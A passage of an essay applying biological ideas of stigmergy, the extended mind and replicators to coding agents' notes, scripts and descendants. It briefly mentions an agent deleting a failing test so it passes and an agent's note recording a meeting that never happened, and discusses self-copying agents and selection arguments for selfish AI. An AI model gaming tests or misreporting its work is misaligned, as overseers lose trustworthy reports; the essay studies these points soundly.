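The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé noticed that when termites rebuild a damaged nest, the state of the structure prompts each worker's next action. In 1959 he named this process *stigmergy*, in which a trace left in the surroundings guides later work by the same animal or another one. Theraulaz and Bonabeau write in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that the idea explained how insects in a colony can seem to work alone while their work fits together.

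An animal that can see how much of its work is done doesn't have to remember its progress. An artifact might therefore be part of its user because it serves as memory, regardless of which genes influence it or who maintains it.

### Half-built nests

Termites build pillars from scented soil pellets. At first they drop the pellets at random. A larger heap gives off more scent and attracts more workers carrying pellets, so it grows faster than its neighbours. If there are too few workers, the scent fades before another worker arrives and no pillar forms.

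Solitary wasps of the genus *Paralastor* show more clearly how a structure can replace memory. They dig a nest hole, line it with mud and build a mud funnel over the entrance in five stages. The result of each stage prompts the next. In 1978 the researcher Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A round hole normally prompts a wasp to start a funnel, and this wasp did not use any other record of having already built one.

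A coding agent that works from a task list could make a similar mistake. If somebody unticks a finished task, the next session may do it again.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that if a wasp can't tell its own work from another's, two wasps can complete one nest. They see this as a possible step from solitary life towards cooperation. It also means a half-built funnel guides whichever wasp finds it, so a structure can guide an animal without belonging to that animal in particular.

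### A trail of slime

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell without a brain, leaves a mat of nonliving slime as it crawls in search of food. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether the slime works as a record of where the cell has been.

In the first experiment, slime molds chose between two paths to identical food, with slime on only one path. Of 40 slime molds, 39 took the clean path. When both paths had slime, they showed no preference, so slime does not stop them from going somewhere if nowhere else is left to explore.

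The researchers then placed a U-shaped barrier between each slime mold and some sugar. The sugar spread through the jelly underneath and drew the slime mold into the U, where it had to move away from the sugar to reach it. On clean jelly, 23 of 24 slime molds got to the sugar within five days. On jelly already coated with slime from other slime molds, only 8 of 24 did, and they spent almost ten times as long crossing ground they had already explored. Without the barrier, the coating made no clear difference, so it must have made the slime molds' own trails useless rather than hiding the sugar or slowing them down.

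The slime on the two paths came from another culture of the same laboratory stock, not from the slime mold that had to choose. Like the wasp, a slime mold can respond to traces it did not leave. *Physarum* also thickens the tubes in its body near food, and *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, treats these thickened tubes as a memory of where the food was. So the same organism has one record that is plainly part of its body and another in the slime it leaves behind.

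### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated whether an outside record can be part of a mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend what they call "active externalism", the view that the environment plays an active part in thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. As the philosopher Gertler describes him, Otto keeps a notebook of useful information that most people would simply memorise, and he consults it when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers think this information functions like an ordinary belief, and that "it just happens that this information lies beyond the skin" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*).

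Clark and Chalmers's general rule is that when part of the world does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Spurrett notes that Clark has compared this rule with the extended phenotype. Both arguments classify things by what they do rather than where they are.

The extended mind and the extended phenotype still cover different things. Gertler's summary includes a person who always keeps a calculator clipped to her and uses it consistently. On Clark and Chalmers' view, the calculator may be part of her thinking. It fails Dawkins' rule, because she did not make it and her alleles gain nothing from it. A beaver's dam can meet Dawkins' rule, but we have no reason to suppose that beavers use dams to remember things.

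The conclusions also differ. Dawkins classifies the dam as an effect of beaver genes, which does not make it part of the beaver's body. Clark and Chalmers claim that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, which bears directly on where an individual ends.

Some critics reply that ink marks have meaning only because people agree on it, while brain states have meaning of their own. This objection is harder to apply to a language model, because the model learned from text that people wrote. If depending on people for meaning disqualifies the web firm's notes file, it may also disqualify much of what happens inside the model.

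### A folded page

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much memory an outside record can replace, which philosophers' examples do not show. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

They call an observation o an artifact if an agent that observes o must have observed something different, o′, earlier. In their example, Alice reads a few pages at a time and folds the corner of the page where she stops. She can see a folded page (A), an unfolded page (B) or something unrelated (C). In her world, A appears only after B, so whenever she sees a folded page, she knows she saw it unfolded before.

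In this definition, the artifact is the sight of the folded page, not the page itself. One could call such an observation a *telltale* to distinguish it from the lasting things agents make. The definition is strict. If Alice's brother also folded pages in her books, a folded corner would no longer guarantee that she had been there. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that much external memory does not provide certainty, and they leave such cases for future work.

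Their main theorem says that telltales shorten the history an agent needs. A history H is a sequence of observations and actions. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that H contains m observations, including a telltale o and the earlier observation o′ that it reveals. Let H′ be the same history with o′ deleted, which leaves m − 1 observations. If O(t+1) is the next thing the agent will observe, then

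I(O(t+1); H) = I(O(t+1); H′)

The shorter history is as good a guide to the next observation as the full one. To prove this, Martin and colleagues split the information in the full history into two parts:

I(O(t+1); H) = I(O(t+1); H′) + I(O(t+1); o′ | H′)

The last term is what o′ adds for someone who already has H′. It is zero because H′ contains o, which reveals the deleted observation o′. The argument can be repeated to delete more observations. If a history of ten observations has three telltales that reveal three different earlier observations, seven observations are enough. If all three reveal the same one, only that one can be deleted, which leaves nine.

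The proof requires slightly more than the definition provides, because it deletes an observation at a known point in the history. If Alice might have put the book down two days ago or five, the fold shows that she stopped but not when, so she can't always put the missing observation back in its place. The theorem still holds for telltales that also show when the observation occurred.

### Testing for outside memory

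The theorem concerns how short a perfect record could be. It does not show that a learner with little memory will benefit, so Martin and colleagues also ran experiments. Their formal definition compares an environment with telltales to a copy where added noise makes them unreliable. An agent *externalizes memory* if agents of the same design and the same or smaller size do worse in the copy. In the experiments, they look for a more demanding result, that a smaller agent with the artifact does at least as well as a larger agent without it.

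The agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. They earned one point each time they reached it and then went back to the start, so an agent's total reward is the number of times it got there. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. An agent could see at most its own cell and the eight around it, but not the walls or the goal.

The simplest agents were linear. For each of the four possible moves, they multiplied every visible pixel by a learned weight, added up the results, and usually chose the move with the highest total. They had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per move. Martin and colleagues trained each version 30 times from different random starting points. These are the average rewards, rounded to whole numbers:

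| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

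With the shortest path drawn on the grid, an agent with 16 weights per move reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per move, the difference between 64 and 16. But their results suggest that 48 is closer to a minimum, because the 64-weight agent did not match the smaller one, and an agent without a path needed about 256 weights to earn a similar reward. By that comparison, the path replaced up to about 240 weights.

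The linear agents' results are also weakened by the way the researchers limited the number of weights, which was to narrow the view. The agent with 16 weights saw a square of 4 by 4 pixels, so a path could have made up for a narrow view as well as for a small memory. The researchers also tested neural networks that always received the whole view. A network with three layers of 16 units reached the goal 4,313 times with the shortest path visible and 3,658 times without it, so the path did more than compensate for a narrow view.

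### Paths the agent did not make

The case most relevant to an AI agent's notes is a path the agent makes itself. In the last experiment, each move drew a faint line from the old cell to the new one, and the program erased pixels at random so that old lines faded. The agent received no reward for leaving or following a path.

The agent with 256 weights per move passed the test because it earned 7,599 with its own path, more than the 6,434 the larger 400-weight agent earned without one. The evidence was weaker at 400 weights, where the p-value was 0.11, above the 0.05 threshold Martin and colleagues had chosen.

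Even the success at 256 weights is uncertain. Without a path, the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256, so it was easy to beat. When both agents had 256 weights, the one with the fading path scored 757 points more than the one without. That is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, too little to rule out chance by the researchers' threshold. The average was higher with the path at all five sizes, so a real but small benefit seems likely.

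The artifacts that the researchers put on the grid generally helped more. These were the shortest path, a path eight steps longer than necessary, a path that headed for the goal and then veered away, a random path, and a set of landmarks such as circles and triangles. Linear agents passed the test with each of them at one or more sizes. Since even a misleading path could help, the agents were not simply following the lines.

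We therefore can't conclude that a thing is part of the agent because it is useful. The landmarks were useful, but the agent did not make, change or maintain them. They may have worked by making places easier to tell apart, which is closer to seeing than to remembering.

Martin and colleagues take three requirements for external memory from earlier work, which researchers had already applied to the slime mold's trail. The memory must be useful and changeable, and some process must select what is relevant. The fading path meets all three requirements, whereas the agent can read the fixed paths but not change them. They suggest that reading may matter more than writing and that the requirements may need refining.

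The landmarks are not a direct counterexample to Clark and Chalmers' view, because that view does not depend on who made the resource. But if usefulness were enough, a mountain that a walker steers by would be part of the walker's mind, so some further condition has to exclude it. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, whom Martin and colleagues cite, requires constant access to the resource and a way to settle what is relevant. These requirements could separate Otto's notebook from the mountain, but not from a printed map that Otto always carried.

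### Would the result hold for language models?

The agents on the grid learned their weights while the path was in view. A commercial model's weights stay fixed while it works for the web firm, so its notes can't reduce the number of weights it needs to learn. They might instead let the firm use a smaller model.

The firm could test this by giving the same hundred repair jobs to a small and a large model of the same kind, with and without the notes. It should also try notes that an engineer has written, as the equivalent of the fixed paths. Suppose the models completed these numbers of jobs:

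| | No notes | Notes the agent wrote | Notes an engineer wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 50 | 72 | 74 |
| Larger model | 70 | 80 | 81 |

In this invented result, the smaller model with its own notes beats the larger one without notes, which meets the condition that Martin and colleagues used. But the engineer's notes work just as well, so the firm would have learned that notes are useful without learning whether they are part of the agent. The same design would work for a skill file, a procedure that an agent writes down for later use.

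ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra do not show how the model would perform with no record of its past, because it had some record in both the plain harness and the one that preserved its reasoning.

Notes are also likely to fail sometimes. The slime mold's trail was useless on ground already covered in slime, and a notes file that marks every fault as urgent gives just as little guidance. Notes can also be false, so a model's notes are evidence about the past but don't make it certain. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent recorded a meeting that never took place. By the strict definition, the sight of that note was not a telltale, because the note did not guarantee that there had been a meeting.

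### Agents that reuse their own posts

Outside the laboratory, some agents do appear to rely on what they wrote earlier. In *Autoreflection* (2026), the philosopher Holly Lewis examined 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that keeps an agent's identity, character and memory in text files. OpenClaw loads these files each time it wakes the agent, and the agent can edit them.

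People could also pose as agents on Moltbook, so Lewis looked for signs of automation. An agent called void_watcher answered three comments within 1.1 seconds, each with a different, substantial reply. Nobody could have typed the replies that fast, or prepared them long in advance, since the comments were only about three minutes old.

In one post, void_watcher claimed to have consulted its own earlier posts in four of the site's forums to keep its arguments consistent. An agent's description of its methods is not good evidence by itself, but Lewis also found void_watcher reusing its earlier work in the record. It coined a term in one post, cited it by name in another and used it again in a reply. It also accepted another agent's suggested addition to a language it had invented, saying the addition was worth developing in the next version. That version never appeared because the account stopped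 posting after about two days.

A second agent, eudaemon_0, picked up the term *isnād* from an agent that assisted a Muslim household. An *isnād* is the chain of narrators through which a saying of the Prophet Muhammad was passed down, and scholars judged a saying by checking every link. eudaemon_0 began using the term to discuss how agents could check who had written and audited a piece of code. Because eudaemon_0 kept using the term across sessions, Lewis infers that it had stored the term either in its memory files or in its public posts.

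Lewis could not see the private files, so we don't know whether the agent relied on them or on its posts. If it relied on the posts, a public website was serving as its memory and also guiding other agents. Of the 4,618 posts and comments by others that used the word, 69% named neither agent. Like the half-built funnel, the term affected later work whether or not anyone knew where it came from.

Lewis describes the files an agent reads as part of what makes it up, since two agents with identical weights can diverge if they read different files. They can, but that doesn't settle whether the files are part of the agent. Identical twins who read different newspapers may also come to hold different opinions, and the newspapers are not part of the twins. Lewis also didn't compare agents with and without their files, so the posts show that agents reused files but not how much they gained from it.

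### Memory in the web firm's four artifacts

None of these sources covers the web firm, so each verdict is an inference based on two tests. The first, from the grid experiments, is whether a smaller model with the artifact does at least as well as a larger one without it. The second, from Clark and Chalmers, is whether the artifact does a job that we would call remembering or reasoning if it happened inside the agent.

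The notes file is the best candidate for a part of the agent. The agent has constant access to it, and it holds what a person in the same job would remember. A smaller model with the notes might well do as much as a larger model without them. But the notes are not tied to one agent. If the firm gave the file to a second agent, it would serve both equally well, and on Clark and Chalmers' view, one file would seem to be part of two minds. Some people may accept that, but it would be awkward for anyone who wants to count agents or shut one down.

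The **helper script** stores a procedure instead of a record of events. Any model that can run it can do the conversion, so the script could easily pass the first test. It resembles the calculator in the second test if the agent uses it consistently. But a downloaded conversion program would pass both tests in the same way, so writing the script gives the agent no special claim to it.

The code of the **monitoring job** works as a memory for the agent. If the agent once added a special rule for a slow website, a later session that reads the rule learns about the earlier fault, much as the state of the funnel guides the wasp. The job also reports events that the agent never observed, such as a site that crashed at night, and in this role it is more like a sense organ. A larger model could not make up for the job's absence, since no model is running at night. The first test would then show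 a benefit that has nothing to do with memory.

The web shop can't serve as the agent's memory while the agent has no contact with it. Before the handover, the agent would have constantly consulted the shop's code, which recorded many of the agent's decisions. If the customer hired the firm again, the agent could relearn those decisions from the code. But other people would have changed some of it by then, so the agent could no longer be sure which decisions had been its own.

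## Artifacts that are copied and inherited

A young beaver that stays with its family may inherit the dam, but one that settles on another stream has to build its own. A computer can copy an agent's script exactly, and a new agent can receive the copy while the original stays in place. Dawkins' rule treats an artifact as an effect of something else that is copied, such as a gene or a model's weights. If the artifact is copied too, it might itself function partly like a gene.

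### Burrows as replicators

*The extended replicator* (Sterelny, Smith and Dickison, 1996) proposed that genes are not the only replicators in biology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the view, a replicator is anything that helps an organism develop and is adapted to pass on similarity between generations. This includes the songs that young birds learn and some of the microbes that live in other organisms. It can also include burrows. An animal's genes influence the kind of burrow it digs, but if successive generations use the same burrows, the features of those burrows are also passed down without going through DNA. Dawkins would call such a burrow an extended phenotype of genes for digging. The encyclopedia suggests that either description can be translated into the other, but that each makes different cases easy to describe.

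Sterelny and colleagues require a replicator to be copied by a process whose biological function is copying, which excludes things like thumbs that merely recur in each generation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), thinks this requirement is too strict. Evolutionary theory has to explain how special copying mechanisms arose from haphazard copying, and it can't do so if nothing counts as a replicator until natural selection has shaped a copying mechanism. Sterelny answers that evolution did not need replicators in its early stages.

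Under Godfrey-Smith's own definition, which does not mention functions, Y is a *replicate* of X if Y is similar to X, and X helped to cause Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does all the copying. A child's thumb is not a replicate of the mother's because it doesn't get its shape from hers, which is why a scar on her thumb doesn't appear on the child's. Godfrey-Smith thinks that some nests may be replicates.

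A burrow that several generations use has lasted a long time without producing another burrow. To pass the test, it would have to affect the shape of new burrows, for instance if young animals raised in an unusually long tunnel dug long tunnels elsewhere. The crosses between oldfield mice and deer mice gave no sign of this, since differences between burrows were associated with differences in the animals' DNA.

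A script easily qualifies as a replicator, because any fault introduced into it appears in every later copy. But Godfrey-Smith points out that a thing can be a replicator with respect to some changes and not others. A copy of the script includes every change to its text but none of the changes made to the server where it ran.

The case is less clear when an agent reads an old script and writes a new one in another programming language. Learned birdsong also changes form, from sound to a structure in the young bird's brain and back to sound, and Godfrey-Smith still considers it a good candidate for a replicator. But the more causes affect the result, the less sense it makes to pick out one ancestor. If the agent looked at ten scripts before writing its own, and also drew on its training, the new script has no definite parent.

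### What the beaver and its dam cannot do together

Replication is a relation between a copy and its original, while reproduction involves whole individuals. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives three conditions for reproduction. Something must produce a new individual, which rules out growth. One or more particular individuals must be mainly responsible for it, which rules out individuals that appear without definite parents. Those responsible must be of broadly the same kind as the new individual, which rules out making waste and artifacts. A beaver that builds a dam has not reproduced, because the dam is a different kind of thing from the beaver.

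In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the biologist Paul Rainey asks how something that a lineage makes for itself could become an inherited part of it. The maker and artifact would have to reproduce together, and these combinations would have to differ in ways that their offspring inherit. Rainey thinks that dams, termite mounds and cities don't meet these conditions, because each generation must rebuild them and they form no line of parents and offspring. "Must rebuild" is too strong for a dam that one family maintains for decades, but even that dam isn't copied when young beavers leave to look for a stream of their own.

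Rainey's closest biological example of success is the *peroxisome*, a small compartment in the cells of plants, animals and fungi. It has no DNA and assembles from proteins that the cell's own genes encode, yet when a cell divides, both new cells receive peroxisomes. An agent's tools can be passed on in much the same way. If the web firm copies the agent's whole folder to start a second agent, the second agent gets its own complete set of scripts, including any peculiarities of the original set.

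Software relies on computers to make its copies, and a copied file contains no material from the original, but neither fact is a reason to deny that software reproduces. The philosopher James Griesemer makes such material overlap part of the definition of reproduction. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses such as HIV clearly reproduce and evolve without it, since an infected cell makes every part of the new virus particle.

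Reproduction is harder to tell from growth. Growers have produced all the Red Delicious apple trees in the world from pieces of one tree that lived in Iowa. Some biologists would count these trees as parts of a single scattered individual, because they are genetically almost identical. By that reasoning, a script on a thousand computers would be one scattered script. Godfrey-Smith rejects genetic novelty as a general requirement for reproduction, since bacteria evolve even though they usually divide without much of it. He prefers to say that there is no sharp boundary between growth and reproduction. For software, a useful sign is whether the copies can change separately. A thousand installations that all take their updates from one source are like branches of one tree, but if a thousand owners each edit their own copy, it is more natural to call the copies offspring.

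### Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch

Zhao and Zhao, who moved a running agent from Codex to Claude, have also built agents that have offspring. In *Code Is the Body*, they describe an agent as three things, A = (B, S, R). B is the *body*, a versioned collection of files that includes the agent's code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests. S is its *private state*, meaning its memories, passwords, logs and unfinished tasks. R is the *reasoner*, the outside model that the agent consults, which its owner can replace. A human custodian holds the body and the private state and decides which changes to accept. Three operations act on the body:

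- **evolve(B, c) → B′** produces a changed body B′ in response to some pressure c, such as a user's request or a past failure. B′ replaces B only after tests and a person's approval.
- **descend(B, m) → (B_d, S_d)** makes a descendant with a copied body B_d, a new mission m and an empty private state S_d.
- **transfer(B_p, B_d, Δ) → B′_d** lets a descendant adopt a change Δ that its parent made after they separated, or one that another agent made. It can also decline.

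A program called Genesis creates a descendant by copying the parent's files, rewriting the name and mission in them, and starting a separate version history. It then runs the tests the descendant inherited and records the birth only if they pass.

The developers made a line of four agents. The first, Lucy, had a minimal program with an identity, a memory and some tests. Adam could also operate day to day and learn from a parent or from other agents. Seth could take on delegated tasks and scheduled jobs, and Enoch could propose and test changes to its own body. Each agent kept a body like its parent's and added to it, so the line appears to meet Godfrey-Smith's three conditions, though Zhao and Zhao don't discuss them. A new name in a file would be weak evidence of a new individual, but Enoch's version history can diverge from Seth's, which is better evidence.

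Genesis passed all 29 of its tests, and Enoch passed all 753 of its own. Genesis also made a new descendant from the published version of Enoch, and the descendant passed the tests it had inherited. These results show that the software copies bodies, keeps private state out of them and blocks failed births as its developers intended. Most tests used simulated services, and the checks ran without a live model. The results don't show whether the agents work reliably for months, or whether a specialised descendant does its job better than its parent.

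The evidence about descent is also narrow. One team produced a single line in which no agent had a sibling, so there were no rival variants for selection to act on. Outsiders can inspect Enoch but not Lucy, Adam or Seth. Zhao and Zhao did not run a complete transfer, in which an agent finds a later change in its parent and adopts it. They also did not measure whether an agent behaves the same way after its model changes. That is the most important gap, because their division between body and reasoner implies that an agent can lose its model and remain the same agent.

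### Are the weights or the files the genome?

If the weights play the role of the gene, the helper script is something they produce. *Code Is the Body* instead treats the script as part of the body that descendants inherit, and the weights as an outside service that is not copied to descendants.

Organisms can also inherit one partner without the other. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. According to Godfrey-Smith, the fungus can release spores on its own, and these form new lichens if they meet suitable algae. Likewise, an agent's body copied without a model can't do anything until it is paired with one, which may be the model its parent used or a different one.

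Finding out what an agent's descendants inherit from each source would require checking which differences between parents reappear in their offspring. Biologists measure this as *heritability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, roughly, as the slope of the line that relates the offspring's average trait to the parent's. With a slope of 0.5, a parent ten points above average has offspring that are, on average, five points above.

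No published experiment has measured this for agents, but a simple one is possible. The experimenters would pair many different bodies with many different models at random and count how many of a hundred repair jobs each agent completes. They would then make descendants in three ways. Suppose the results were these:

| What a descendant keeps from its parent | Slope |
|---|---|
| Body and model | 0.8 |
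| Body, with a model chosen at random | 0.5 |
| Model, with a body chosen at random | 0.3 |

In this example, descendants would inherit skill at repairs through both routes, but more through the body. The two smaller slopes add up to the larger one only because the invented effects are independent. In practice, some bodies would probably work better with some models than with others. The balance could also differ for other traits, since a habit of writing tests first might come almost entirely from the instructions in the body, and a talent for mathematics from the weights.

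The result also depends on which agents the experimenters compare. If every agent ran on the same model, the slope for the model alone would be zero, because there would be no differences between models to inherit. The weights might still be responsible for most of what the agents produce. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes how each generation produces another complex organism, which takes the whole life cycle, from what transmits the differences between parents to their offspring. He uses the term "replicator" only for answers to the second question.

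So there may be no single genome. Among a firm's own agents, which all use one commercial model, the bodies are the better candidate because they carry the inherited differences. The weights fit better among rival models in the same harness. An agent can contain two lines of descent, as an animal cell does. The cell's mitochondria, which supply it with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, keep a few genes of their own and multiply partly on their own schedule.

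### Why beavers do not inherit chipped teeth

Two obstacles keep a chipped tooth or a learned skill from changing the DNA sequence in a beaver's eggs or sperm. First, in mammals, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm separate from the rest of the body early in life, so a mutation in a skin cell passes to the cells that descend from it but not to the beaver's young. Second, the sequence of units in DNA determines the sequence of units in a protein, but cells have no process that works in the opposite direction. Francis Crick called this principle the *central dogma*. Even if an altered protein reached an egg, the cell could not change its DNA to match.

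Reproductive cells are less separate from the rest of the body in plants. Each branch of an oak grows from its own tip and makes its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation at the tip can reach the seeds of that branch. Godfrey-Smith explains that the growing tips of the grape Pinot meunier have three layers of cells, one of which carries a mutation that makes the plant smaller and its grapes ripen earlier. Pollen and ovules come from a different layer, so seeds don't carry the mutation. Cuttings contain all three layers, so growers have been able to preserve the mutation for hundreds of years by planting them. Whether a vine's descendants inherit the mutation therefore depends on how growers copy the vine.

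Copying an agent's files is like taking a cutting from a plant. The copy includes whatever the agent has changed since it started, because software has no germline, the separate set of cells that animals keep for reproduction. Zhao and Zhao built a similar barrier into their system. Descendants don't inherit an agent's memories, and they inherit changes to its body only if a person approves them. But Zhao and Zhao admit that the part of the system that edits files has wider access than a finished product should allow, and that some of the protection depends on people following procedures, which a beaver's germline does not.

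A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but this is only a convention. A developer can save records of the work and train the next model on them. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, did this with an agent that controls robots by writing programs. They trained a new model on records of the attempts that an independent checker had judged successful. The new model beat the original in every part of a test of robot manipulation. Gao and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they have not shown that such a system could keep improving without people.

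In this way, a change that begins in an artifact can end up in the weights. Godfrey-Smith imagined an organism that breaks down its DNA after using it to make proteins and later rebuilds the DNA from the proteins, so that its young inherit any change to a protein's sequence. No known organism does this, but a developer who trains a model on an earlier model's work comes close. The result is less exact than copying a file, because training blends each record with many others. Gao and colleagues warn against confusing training with storing information in files. If an agent improves after storing a new skill in a file, its model hasn't necessarily learned anything.

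Rainey describes retraining as *Lamarckian* inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire during life. In Rainey's view, a widely used AI system can accumulate improvements this way without reproducing, because its developers keep updating the same system.

The barrier in animals keeps both useful learning and damage from reaching the genes, but software can pass on both. Suppose the web firm's agent wrongly records that a payment service rejects orders under five pounds. Every agent that starts with a copy of that note will make the same mistake, and training on their work could put the mistake into a model's weights. Gao and colleagues accept changes to their system only after automatic checks and an outside evaluation. Such checks are good at catching a program that crashes but less likely to catch a false belief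 about a payment service, because there may be no test for it.

### If the web firm made a second agent

Suppose the web firm makes a second agent for a new office by descent from the first. No source describes such a case, so what follows is an inference from Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate and the three parts of an agent in *Code Is the Body*.

The notes file counts as memory, so it belongs to the private state and the second agent starts without it. When one agent moves to a new model, by contrast, its notes go with it. Leaving the file behind makes sense because it may hold customers' details, but the second agent will then have to rediscover faults the first has already found. The firm could avoid this by moving the general lessons into the instructions that form part of the body. The second agent would then inherit those lessons, along with any errors in them. If the firm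 copied the whole file instead, the file would be a replicator by Godfrey-Smith's definition.

The helper script is a tool, so it belongs to the body and the second agent inherits it exactly. It did poorly under Dawkins' rule, but it can be a replicator without helping the weights that produced it. If the firm has two conversion scripts and staff keep copying the more reliable one into new projects, that script spreads in place of the other, whichever model wrote it. One can treat the script as an effect of the weights or follow the script's own copies, and the same choice applies to Sterelny and colleagues' burrows.

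The code for the monitoring job can be in the body, as Seth's code for scheduled jobs was, but the login to the rented server belongs to the private state. The second agent therefore inherits the code but has to start its own monitoring job, much as a young beaver inherits the tendency to build but still needs a dam. The firm probably wants this, because if the second agent's job watched the same websites with the same login, both jobs might restart a site at once.

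The web shop is not in the agent's folder, so the second agent does not inherit it. The shop can still have offspring. If the customer copies it to open another shop under a different brand, and different people then maintain the two, the old shop is the parent of the new one. The new shop inherits the agent's code and every change that others have made since the handover. If the customer only runs the same shop on a second server to handle more visitors, the shop has grown rather than reproduced. Neither kind of copying needs the agent, and the shop's line could continue after the firm had deleted the agent and all its descendants.

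## Where the biological comparisons mislead

Calling a copied web shop the offspring of the old one is accurate, because its code and faults come from the old shop. But the word also falsely suggests that the old shop has a stake in the new one. Biological terms often bring in extra ideas like this, so we need a way to decide which of these ideas to keep.

### Similarities that explain something

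The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts. In her best-known example, which compares gas molecules to billiard balls, motion and collision belong to the *positive analogy*, the features the two are known to share. Colour belongs to the *negative analogy*, the known differences, because billiard balls have it and molecules don't. The *neutral analogy* contains the features nobody has checked yet. Scientists who use an analogy to make a prediction are guessing that a neutral feature is shared.

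Beavers and coding agents both leave lasting things that change the conditions for whoever comes later. Unlike a beaver, an agent has no genes, and a person can copy it in the middle of a task. Whether a good artifact helps its maker to spread is still an open question for most agents, because it depends on how customers choose models.

However many features two things share, the philosopher Paul Bartha requires those features to be connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred. No important difference can break that connection in the new case. For example, dolphins are shaped like sharks, and since this shape reduces drag, we can infer that dolphins swim fast. We can't infer that they have gills, because a shark's shape doesn't explain its gills.

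Hendrycks' argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish has the same weakness. The features that AI systems share with wild animals explain selfishness only if nobody guides the selection, so Boudry and Friederich prefer the comparison with domestication.

They also treat whether AI development is natural selection as a matter of degree. Following Godfrey-Smith, they judge cases by criteria such as how accurately things are copied and how much a thing's success depends on its own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating. Human societies are another, since they can grow at different rates without producing clear offspring.

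### Beavers and loudspeakers

Beavers seem to build in response to cues, whereas a coding agent usually works to a specification. The best-known evidence about beavers comes from the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson. According to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, he caught four adults in the 1960s and raised some of their young in isolation. When he released the young into running water, they built nearly perfect dams on their first attempt. In still or very slow water, they burrowed into the mud and built nothing.

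Wilsson then played the beavers recordings of running water. They built over the loudspeaker, even when it stood on dry concrete. In another test, a clear pipe let water escape silently through a dam while a loudspeaker played the sound of a leak. The beavers covered the loudspeaker and ignored the pipe, although they could see the water escaping. Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver* adds that the structures they built near the loudspeakers usually weren't dams.

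These popular accounts imply that beavers respond to a single cue, the sound of flowing water, but other research suggests that sound is one of several. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, separated flowing water from its sound and found that a young captive beaver avoided the sound. The finding comes from a single animal in artificial conditions, so it may not be typical.

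*Building activity of beavers* (Żurowski 1992) describes beavers that conservationists had returned to two lake districts in Poland. The beavers built 27 dams at 17 sites, and Żurowski could hear flowing water at only one of those sites before they built. He never found them building on a nearby river with many noisy places. He suggested that the sound of water mainly alerts beavers to damage in an existing dam, which would fit Wilsson's test with the pipe. But Żurowski relied on human hearing, and beavers may notice quieter sounds.

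Some of the Polish dams also look planned. On one forest brook, beavers used up the winter food around their ponds, then built another dam a few dozen metres downstream. The new pool let them reach more trees, and they took the branches back upstream to their store. The beavers might have foreseen this benefit, or they might simply build wherever the water is too shallow for safe feeding. Żurowski's observations fit both explanations.

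Jordan Kennedy, a Harvard researcher, measured streams on Blackfeet land, where floods wash out the beaver dams each spring. Martinez Beavers' *Beavers Go to Harvard* reports her finding that beavers started to rebuild once the flow had dropped far enough, which happened at different times in different places. She remarks that the sound of water can't be enough to make beavers build, since they don't try to dam Niagara Falls.

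A coding agent can build something that has never existed, such as a monitoring job the web firm requests for a kind of failure none of its customers has had. So a good design doesn't have to be evidence of past selection. Dams probably suit beavers partly because beavers with worse dams left fewer young, but a web shop that suits its customer probably does so because the customer explained what it needed and the model understood. Dawkins' rule can still classify the shop as an effect of the weights, but past selection among shops doesn't explain why the shop has a discount page.

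Foresight also weakens the predictions of niche construction theory. Earthworms can't prepare for the soil their descendants will live in. A firm that expects its new websites to crash more often can test for this before it changes models, which removes the lag.

The best reply is that agents aren't always guided by the purpose of their work. Training strengthens whatever habits score well, whether or not anyone intended them. Suppose the firm asks its agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. It has removed the sign of a fault but not the fault itself, much like a beaver that covers a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water while real water escapes through a pipe.

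The firm could adapt Wilsson's test to find out how common this is. It would set off an alarm on a website that worked properly, and break another website in a way that no alarm detected. If an agent instructed to keep customers' sites running worked on the first site and ignored the second, it would be responding to the alarm itself. The firm could then tell the agent that the alarm was faulty. If this one sentence fixed the problem, the agent would differ from a beaver in an important way. The loudspeaker experiments could therefore be a good model for some of an agent's mistakes, though not for how it designs a shop.

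### One set of weights, many agents

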